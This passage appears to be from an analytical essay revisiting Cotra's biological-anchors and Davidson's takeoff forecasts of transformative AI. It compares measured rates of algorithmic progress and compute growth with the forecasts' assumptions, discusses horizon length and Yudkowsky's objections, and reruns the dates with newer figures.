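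The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty. This method can compare models that never took the same test. Efficiency is measured by how much less computation later models need to reach the same capability. The main estimate was that the computation needed fell by a factor of six each year, while two other methods gave factors of 10 and 20.

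So a broader measure gave a faster rate, the opposite of what Cotra expected. This doesn't fully answer her worry, because developers tune their models for many of these benchmarks too. Ho thinks this tuning makes fast estimates only slightly less believable, since some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

### Why the measured rate is in dispute

Most of these estimates use models that companies happened to build. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and plot how much computation each new model needed to reach it. With only a few models at each level, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the computation to train. If that rate held for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

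Statistical models like the one in the 2024 language study make better use of the data but need stronger assumptions. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this study treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at any given time. Some are ahead, and if they also have the most computation, it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Correcting for this could make growth as much as nine times slower, according to Epoch AI. Yet in 2025 Whitfill and two co-authors also estimated growth of about threefold a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

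Agreement on a rate near three times a year can be misleading, too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three estimates that seem to confirm one another: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, Dario Amodei's guess of about four times a year, and an estimate of about three times a year based on the falling price of using AI models. But the last reflects the cost of running a finished model, which can fall without any change in what it takes to train the best one.

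The most detailed challenge comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the inventions behind the trend. At the rate in the 2024 study, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers undid the improvements in a small modern language model one by one and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the model with all of them in place was only 7.9 times as efficient as an older type of network. Even with generous allowances for innovations they had not tested, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

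They then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the usual design for language models before the Transformer arrived in 2017, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage widened as they used more computation. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose that an LSTM's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) as its training computation C grows, while a Transformer's error falls faster, in proportion to C^(−b). The factor by which the Transformer reduces the computation needed is then proportional to

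C^(1 − a/b)

Because b is larger than a, this factor keeps growing as C grows. A single invention can therefore look like steady progress for years, as long as developers keep training larger models.

Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers raised efficiency by a factor of 352. They attribute a further factor of 3.7 to the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion instead of putting most of the extra computation into size. All the other innovations they include contribute a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. The first two changes, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of this gain measured in orders of magnitude.

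However, their largest experiment used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so small errors in the exponents a and b could greatly change the total. They also had little published guidance on how to train LSTMs well at different sizes, and a better-tuned LSTM would have narrowed the gap.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the rate of progress depends on which older design is used for comparison. They give the example of a developer who trains the same modern design every year on a growing budget. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, which amounts to no progress.

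Cotra's base year is 2020, and GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the biggest gain on Gundlach and colleagues' list came too early to count in a comparison with Cotra's forecast. The remaining gains from 2020 to 2023 multiply to at most 3.7 × 2.6, or nearly 10 times. That is well above the 2.3 times that Cotra's rate gives over three years, but well below the 27 times from tripling every year. The estimate leaves out better training data, which could close much of the gap to 27.

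Scale dependence is also a problem for the formula, which has separate terms for computation and algorithmic efficiency. If some algorithms improve efficiency only in larger training runs, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress.

### Data, post-training and reasoning

Epoch AI now prefers the term "software progress", partly because much of the improvement may not come from algorithms at all. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that most of it comes from better training data. Developers once trained on raw web text, but they now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. Ho finds the argument persuasive but isn't sure it explains everything, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

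Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) separates the effects of newer data and newer model designs. A small team trained models on combinations of designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Using both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, not much faster than Cotra's 1.32.

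The team gives several reasons why this is lower than other estimates. Training runs of this size are too small to benefit from many innovations, and some of the most valuable ones keep very large runs from breaking down rather than saving computation. The datasets are also mostly different selections from the same scrape of the web, so the experiment leaves out synthetic data and text written by experts. On the other hand, careful filtering may help small models more than large ones. A large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and it needs so much text that its developers can't discard most of it.

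All of this is about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. In 2023 Davidson and three co-authors estimated that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training computation would. The most important technique since then is reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem at length. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times more computation, at least on mathematics and science questions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this improvement to the arrival of the Transformer.

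Counting a tenfold gain once raises the five-year total from 243-fold to 2,430-fold, equivalent to a 4.8-fold improvement each year instead of threefold. Ho's guess for all training, including post-training, is higher, at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He admits that this is hard to reconcile with the history of the field. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, and tenfold yearly gains would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, although the two models' designs are not that different.

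Some very high estimates measure only how quickly later developers can match a capability that somebody else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to do this fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Part of the fall comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the computation to train. But distillation works only if somebody has already trained the larger model, so it can't reduce the computation needed for the first TAI in the same way.

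Which improvements to count in an estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the estimate's purpose. Cotra needed to know how far the cost of training the first transformative model would fall. Better data and better post-training reduce that cost, so for her purpose they count as much as a new network design, while catch-up progress mostly doesn't count.

Reasoning training is harder to count as algorithmic progress, because part of its benefit comes from using more computation to answer each question. Davidson's model accounts for longer thinking separately, so adding the full tenfold gain to his rate of algorithmic progress would count some of it twice.

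Davidson's definition of the training requirement creates another overlap. His thought experiment gives the researchers of 2020 two to five years to prepare, and in that time they might well have discovered the Chinchilla rule or the value of filtering their data. Any improvement they would have found is already part of the requirement and shouldn't reduce it again. So even an accurate measurement of progress since 2020 somewhat overstates how wrong the forecasts were.

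### Whether this was the largest error

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra and Davidson did well on spending and chip prices but "got killed on algorithmic progress", where they expected 30% a year and the real figure was 200%. How well this verdict holds up depends on which measurement replaces theirs:

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Compared with Cotra's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
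| Cotra, halving every 2.5 years | 1.32 times | 4 | – |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.57 times | 9.5 | 2.4 times larger |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.68 times | 13 | 3.4 times larger |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language | 2.1 times | 41 | 10 times larger |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 3 times | 243 | 61 times larger |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar for 2025 were off by factors of roughly 2 to 4. The error on algorithms is clearly larger if they improved at either of the two rates measured on language models over the longer period, and about the same size if they improved at either of the two slowest rates.

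The slowest rates are probably too low for the largest models. Hernandez and Brown expected faster progress at the frontier, and the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment used about 10,000 times less computation than GPT-3. A comparison of two OpenAI models also supports a faster rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this kind of improvement requires an efficiency gain of two to five times a year, or between 32 and 3,000 times in five years. Some of that gain may come from learning from larger models, but even the low end is eight times what Cotra expected.

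Of the three trends, Cotra very likely made her largest error up to 2025 on algorithmic progress. It is less clear which error will be largest after 2025, because she also expected growth in physical computation to slow to 1.87 times a year. If computation keeps growing fivefold a year, her forecast for it will fall behind by another factor of 2.7 each year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, her forecast for efficiency will fall behind by another factor of 2.3 each year.

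## How much computation transformative AI was thought to need

Spending, chip prices and algorithms determine how fast the largest training run grows. To forecast a date, Cotra also had to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She based her estimates on comparisons with nature, which she called anchors: what a human brain computes in a second or over a lifetime, what all animal brains computed during evolution, and how much information a genome holds. The anchors' median estimates range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

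### From a brain to a training run

Five of the six anchors start from the FLOP per second that a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Carlsmith put most weight on an estimate based on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and he thought a neuron probably fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to calculate the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which he thought would probably cover learning as well.

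Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, the layer of cells in the eye that first processes visual information. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations per second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation and imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Estimates based on the retina can therefore differ by a factor of 100 million. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do the brain's work, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

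An amount of computation that is enough may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough but not how few would be. His estimate also covers only running a finished system. Nobody had the software for such a system in 2020, although the supercomputer Fugaku already performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, enough for 400 brains at 10¹⁵ each.

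To get from running a model to training one, Cotra used this formula for what she called the neural network anchors:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation that the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. She centred F on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's figure, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. P is the number of parameters, the values that the model learns in training. Judging by existing networks, she expected one parameter for about every 30 FLOP per subjective second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

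K × P^α is the number of data points from which the model has to learn. In a worked example Cotra sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8, and with those values the number is

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds in each data point. If it is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the training run takes

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

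Cotra's own median for horizons of around this length is 3 × 10³⁴, about seven times lower. She combined full probability distributions for the inputs, so her result need not match a calculation that uses one middle value for each.

### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a change made it better. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review, gives the examples of a slot machine, whose result is known within a second, and a new company, whose founder may wait ten years to learn whether it was a good idea. Training compute is proportional to the horizon length, so a horizon of a year requires about 30 million times as much compute as a horizon of a second.

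Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided horizons into short (1 second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (up to 32 years).

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly models learn. GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in virtually every job that involves language. She doubted that a single model could transform the economy unless it picked up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection probably gave people that ability, and it took a generation to test each variation, so training a model to learn equally well might require trials that last months or years.

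She illustrated this with the smaller problem of training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. With a horizon of one hour, 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 prices, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had paid for it.

Developers also have ways to shorten the horizon. Human trainers can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, much as adults praise children for doing their homework. Skills that a model learns on short problems may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 could learn with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Developers could also train a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a decision,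 and then train the model to imitate the result.

In practice, training mixes short and long tasks, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mix. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to tasks on the next timescale up, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

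### The six anchors

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement, in 2020 FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
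| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's draft. Epoch AI's guide gives 10³² for short horizons, 10³⁷ for long horizons and 10³³ for the genome, with weights of 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, which totals 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this by a factor of 1,000, partly because models need much more experience than people (AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes) and partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects.

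She then lowered the probability of the smallest training requirements, because if TAI needed so little computation, somebody would probably have trained it already. She ruled out any requirement below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

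For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the long horizon but replaced the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact instructions for building brains rather than through brains themselves, and that researchers might do the same. She was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. By the same reasoning, the video-game learner should also have cost only two or three million dollars, but researchers had made various attempts at such models without success.

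The evolution anchor is the product of three rough guesses. About 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any moment, and that the average one performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, as much as a nematode (a tiny worm). This gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. She expected researchers to need less, since natural populations were probably far larger than the search required and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than those ancestors performed in one second. She still left a 10% chance that TAI would take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, and thought 25% was defensible but 50% was not.

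### Today's models on this scale

Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. What that amounts to in 2020 terms depends on how fast algorithms improved between 2020 and mid-2025:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Compared with the lifetime median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.32 times (Cotra) | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 times below |
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 times above |
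| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 12 times above |

Developers have passed the median of the lifetime anchor if improvements have exceeded a factor of about 1.8 a year. The rates measured on language models over the longer period are above that threshold, but Cotra's own rate is below it. The margin is smaller than the last row suggests, because the requirement already assumes that researchers in 2020 would have two to five years to prepare. If the first two years of improvements don't count, a threefold yearly gain puts Grok 4 at 1.4 × 10²⁸, barely above the median.

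No AI has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If training runs have already passed the lifetime anchor's median, the absence of such an AI counts slightly against the anchor. Removing the half of its probability below the median cuts its weight from 5% to about 2.6%, which hardly changes the overall forecast.

Even that may be too large a cut. Cotra estimated how much computation would be enough for developers who also had the right data and training environments, and nobody knows whether developers have them. A model also takes time to affect the economy after training. But her argument about what companies would already have done is stronger now than in 2020, because they are spending hundreds of times more and have much more to gain.

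The short-horizon anchor will be a more important test because it carries 20% of the weight. Assuming algorithmic efficiency triples each year, Grok 4 falls short of the anchor's median by a factor of about 80. If someone has secretly increased training computation fivefold each year since Grok 4, the largest run of December 2026 would be equivalent to about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, more than half the median.

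### Whether task lengths can test the horizon anchors

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a different test in his 2026 retrospective. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human. By early 2026 models could do most tasks that take people seconds, and the longest tasks they could do took people almost a day. Alexander concluded that this ruled out the "seconds" anchor. He also thought an anchor of years was unlikely, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces, and he cited a guess that AI would need a horizon of weeks to months before it could seriously improve itself. He therefore judged all three horizon anchors to be off by at least an order of magnitude.

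This confuses two quantities. METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length describes how much experience goes into each data point during training. A model can learn from short data points and go on to complete long tasks, as the Dota system did on a small scale. Language models do this on a much larger scale. They get most of their basic training by predicting the next word or part of a word, about as short as a horizon can be, and they now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this favours the short-horizon anchor. A training run well beyond 10³¹ FLOP, in 2020 terms, that didn't produce TAI would count against that anchor.

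Reasoning training makes the effective horizon harder to classify, because the model is rewarded only after working through a whole problem. If it writes 20,000 words before answering, at three or four words per subjective second, the episode lasts about an hour and a half, well inside the medium range. But the average over all of training can still be short. If one data point in a thousand is an episode of this length and the rest last one second, the effective horizon is about 7 seconds, even though the long episodes use 85% of the computation.

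Each anchor also covers a range of horizons. Alexander cites a guess of weeks to months, which falls where the medium range ends and the long one begins, so that guess doesn't show that all three anchors were wrong.

He adds that the choice of anchor hardly matters, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave the forecast about where the medium-horizon anchor alone would put it. This is nearly right for the median. Cotra gives 35% of the probability to anchors with lower medians than the medium-horizon one, and 35% to anchors with higher medians or to the chance that no anchor is high enough. But she chose these weights by judgement, and doubtful estimates that offset each other don't make the medium-horizon estimate more reliable.

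The high anchors can't offset the chance that TAI arrives by 2030 or 2036, most of which comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. These early dates were also what Open Philanthropy most wanted to know about when it made grants. Short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude, or more than 17 years at the growth that Cotra expected after 2025. That difference is substantial even beside the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the target, though Alexander suggests that the horizon is a minor detail in comparison.

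### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, thought the whole exercise was misguided. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters. One is Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and expected human-level AI by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but AI did not reach human level.

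Cotra would say that Moravec left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake is more basic, because the computation needed for AGI falls as people learn more about how to build it. To predict the date, a forecaster would need to know how that knowledge will grow and how much hardware AGI would take at each stage. Biology provides neither, since it shows only what evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's.

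Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review quotes a passage that uses electricity to make this point. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year a machine can draw 20 watts. People see this is absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains use computation, so the same mistake is harder to notice.

Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI systems got better as they used more power, if they had shown insect-like abilities at about the power of an insect's brain, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation came close to meeting those conditions. Since then, models have kept improving fairly predictably as developers used more computation, which supports his case for using it as the measure. But that trend doesn't show how much computation TAI would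 require, which the anchors were meant to estimate.

Yudkowsky's other objection was that the people who build AGI will use a different method, rather than train a network with 300 trillion parameters using a slightly more efficient version of today's methods. He argued that a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent such a change. When he applied Cotra's rate to the past, it implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2 without the Transformer, or anything else invented after 2017, by using only about twice as much computation. It also implied that the technology of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo.

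Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, answered with figures from computer chess. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But he also said that the old programs basically can't play at the 2015 level on any amount of hardware, which makes algorithms look more important. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that progress in hardware and algorithms is connected, because researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computation to experiment with.

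Later evidence on language models supports part of Yudkowsky's case. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was far larger than a factor of two. But they could still express it as a multiple of computation, as Cotra's formula does. Cotra was more wrong about the rate she assumed than about the form of her model.

Yudkowsky expected new methods to make AI arrive sooner. He granted that they could in principle need more computation, as deep learning had needed more than Moravec imagined. But he thought the computation training actually requires lay somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of childhood, in which a capable mind learns as much as it can from each experience. He expected progress to bring AI training closer to the efficiency of childhood learning.

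### An upper bound or a best guess

Karnofsky accepts much of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build TAI through one enormous run of trial and error. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy and attract money and data until some combination of them can automate enough research. He also thinks that computation probably won't be the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make most of the training unnecessary.

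He used the anchors to decide which probabilities were reasonable. According to the model, by 2060 developers could afford nearly any training run that seems necessary, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore gave TAI a 50% chance by then and had trouble understanding estimates below 25% or above 75%. For 2036 he gave at least 10% and considered anything above 50% too high.

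Carlsmith's argument from the brain supports an upper bound better than a central estimate. If a certain amount of computation is enough, the true requirement can't be higher. But the bound is only as reliable as the claim that the amount is enough, and the brain supports that claim only for running an intelligent system. For training one, the closest thing to a demonstration is evolution, estimated at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

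An upper bound on the computation required can't justify the 50% ceiling for 2036, because it can't rule out early dates. Karnofsky based the ceiling on the possible need for long horizons, the time needed to assemble data and training environments, and his doubt that a new paradigm would appear within 15 years. Yudkowsky could accept the anchors as an upper bound and still expect AI much sooner, but he rejected Cotra's use of them to place the middle of her forecast around 2050.

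### Thinking longer instead of training longer

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about as much computation per subjective second as a brain, with some allowance for less efficient design. In Open Philanthropy's takeoff report, Davidson also considered what developers could gain from "enormous amounts of runtime compute".

Developers would have plenty of computation for running models, because training takes so much more. A cluster that performs 10³² FLOP in three months could then run more than a billion copies of a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Developers could instead run fewer copies and let each one spend longer on a problem or try many solutions. Davidson expected longer thinking to save five years. In a simplified version of his model, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so those five years correspond to roughly two and a half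 orders of magnitude of training.

Reasoning models have since shown that longer thinking can substitute for some training computation. Ho and Berg estimate that the gain in early reasoning models was worth about ten times more training computation, or one OOM. That is less than Davidson's five years imply, and it combines the effects of longer thinking and the extra training that teaches a model to use the time well. The estimate applies to mathematics and science questions, where developers can check answers and reward the right ones. The gain may be smaller in work that is harder to judge.

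Cotra anticipated the basic technique behind reasoning models when she described chaining short steps of reasoning. But she expected such methods to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and thought they were more likely to shorten horizons to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a reason to give the short-horizon anchor more weight than the 20% she chose.

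Astral Codex Ten considers reasoning models the only major break in AI's trends since 2020, but too small a break to be the new paradigm that Yudkowsky predicted. This may understate their importance, because they changed how developers turn computation into ability and improved while developers were holding back from very large training runs. A forecast based on the size of the largest training run doesn't account for that kind of progress.

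However, a developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. Beyond some point, hiring a person is cheaper, so longer thinking can replace only part of the training that Cotra thought necessary.

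## What the forecasts say when the measured rates are put in

Both forecasts take the gap between the largest training run and the training requirement, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, and divide it by the number of orders of magnitude developers add each year. The measured rate is much higher than Cotra and Davidson assumed, and putting it into their models brings the forecast date forward by years.

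### The combined growth rate

Cotra's yearly growth rates from 2025 on, for spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, combine to give:

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

John Crox, who published a report card on Davidson's model in 2025, found the same total in the default settings of its interactive version. In those settings, world output grows 3% a year, the share of output spent on computing hardware grows 19% a year, and the share of that hardware used for training grows 55% a year. Together these multiply physical computation by 1.9 a year. Better software contributes another factor of a little over 1.2, and small gains from other sources bring the total to about 2.5.

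Crox replaced these settings with newer figures from Epoch AI, which had training computation growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or about twelvefold together. Astral Codex Ten puts the combined rate at 10.7-fold. With Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold growth in training computation, the combined rate would be fifteenfold.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander misstates a figure in a way that makes the forecast error look smaller than it was. He correctly gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for yearly growth in physical computation, which matches his total of 10.7, allowing for rounding (3.6 × 3.0 = 10.8). A few paragraphs later, he also gives 3.6 as the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected, but their own inputs multiply to about 2.5.

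The forecast date depends on how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) growth adds each year. The assumed rate of 2.5 times a year adds 0.40 OOM, while the measured rates of 10.7 and 12 times add 1.03 and 1.08. Measured growth is therefore between 2.5 and 3 times as fast as assumed in OOMs, even though 12 is almost five times 2.5.

This comparison is still somewhat unfair to both forecasters, because it sets growth up to 2025 against what they expected later, and both expected a burst of growth followed by a slowdown. Cotra expected spending to grow faster until 2025, which makes her combined rate for those years 7 rather than 2.5. In a simplified calculation in Open Philanthropy's takeoff report, Davidson had effective compute grow by 0.7 OOM a year, or fivefold, once investors "wake up" to what AI is worth, then slow to 0.4 OOM a year when developers can no longer increase their share of the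 world's chips. Using 10.7 for the years after 2025 corrects their estimate of algorithmic progress, but it also assumes that growth in spending won't slow.

### The arithmetic by hand

Without any feedback from AI to research, the waiting time is

years = log₁₀(requirement ÷ starting point) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

Crox put the best models of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson's median requirement is 10³⁶, nine orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes about 23 years, until 2047. At 10.7 times a year, it takes just under nine years, until 2033.

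A starting point of 10²⁹ is also defensible, because that is roughly Grok 4's training compute in 2020 FLOP if algorithms have improved threefold a year. That leaves seven orders of magnitude to cover from mid-2025, which would take 17.6 years at the old rate and 6.8 at the new one, giving 2043 or 2032. The hundredfold change in starting point moves the date considerably at the old rate but hardly at all at the new one.

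About a factor of nine in that hundredfold difference comes from the units. Crox measured effective compute relative to 2022 algorithms, which followed two years of threefold annual progress from those of 2020. The rest is because Grok 4 was larger and came later than the models Crox used. Davidson's report states the requirement in 2020 FLOP, so 10²⁹ is the better number to compare with it if the threefold rate is right.

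### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox started from the interactive version's date for full automation of the economy, 2040. (The 2043 in Davidson's report is the median of his simulations.)

Crox first changed the growth rates. He made the share of chips used for training grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.55-fold, and raised yearly growth in the inputs to hardware research from 1% to 14%. For software, Crox kept Davidson's estimate that each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and had research effort grow 2.4-fold a year. Nobody had measured that rate. Crox worked it out from the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. These changes moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

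The second change lowered the compute requirement for full automation. Crox estimated that companies could use the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Starting at 2.5% and 10²⁷ FLOP, Crox estimated that full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP, one five-thousandth of Davidson's figure. With the original growth rates, this lower requirement alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032.

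With both changes, the model gives late 2028. A hand calculation gives a similar date, late 2029, because 5.3 orders of magnitude take 4.9 years at a growth rate of 12 times per year. Davidson's model also includes AI's help with research, which probably explains its earlier date.

The evidence for these inputs varies a lot in quality:

| Input | Crox's value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in training computation | 4 to 5 times a year | Measured on known models |
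| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | Fitted to published results, with a wide margin of error |
| Effective compute of the best 2024 models | 10²⁷ FLOP | Calculated for one open model, guessed from prices for two others |
| Research tasks that 2024 models could automate | 2.5%, range 1% to 10% | Judgement |
| Effective compute between 1% and 100% of tasks | 6 OOMs | Davidson's judgement |

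Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. The main evidence was a METR test in which the best models of late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering problems as human experts who had about four hours. But doing well on self-contained problems is different from taking over a share of a job. Crox also applied an estimate about AI research to the whole economy, although Davidson assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate. This probably makes the new requirement too low.

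Crox used an estimate of existing AI's abilities to set the requirement itself. Davidson had used the same kind of evidence more cautiously, to rule out some combinations of inputs. According to Open Philanthropy's takeoff report, he drew new inputs for any simulation in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on AI software and hardware.

Under Crox's method, which gives the lower requirement, a higher starting point would not change the date, because the requirement would rise with it. If the 2024 models had been at 10²⁹ FLOP and could still do only 2.5% of research tasks, the method would put full automation at 2 × 10³⁴, and the gap would still be 5.3 OOMs. Combining a start of 10²⁹ with a requirement of 2 × 10³² would shrink the gap to 3.3 OOMs, but only by using the larger estimate of the 2024 models' compute for the start and the smaller one for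 the requirement.

The 2030 date that people usually quote from Crox's work is an average of three scenarios. The central scenario has AI automating every task in 2027 or 2028, the conservative one around 2035, and the aggressive one by the end of 2026, which plainly isn't going to happen. Crox worked these out in a spreadsheet, partly to allow for slower growth in computation, and chose the inputs for each by hand, so the average is not the mean of a probability distribution.

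Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it using Epoch AI's numbers and Crox's own judgement about what AI could already do. With Epoch AI's numbers alone, the model gives late 2034.

### Whether one wrong input explains the late date

Alexander thinks Bio Anchors' forecast was too late mostly because of its estimate of algorithmic progress. In his view, correcting that estimate alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, and also correcting its estimate of growth in computation would have made it look prescient.

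One way to check this is to change one rate at a time. The calculation below starts with Grok 4 in mid-2025 and uses a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP throughout:

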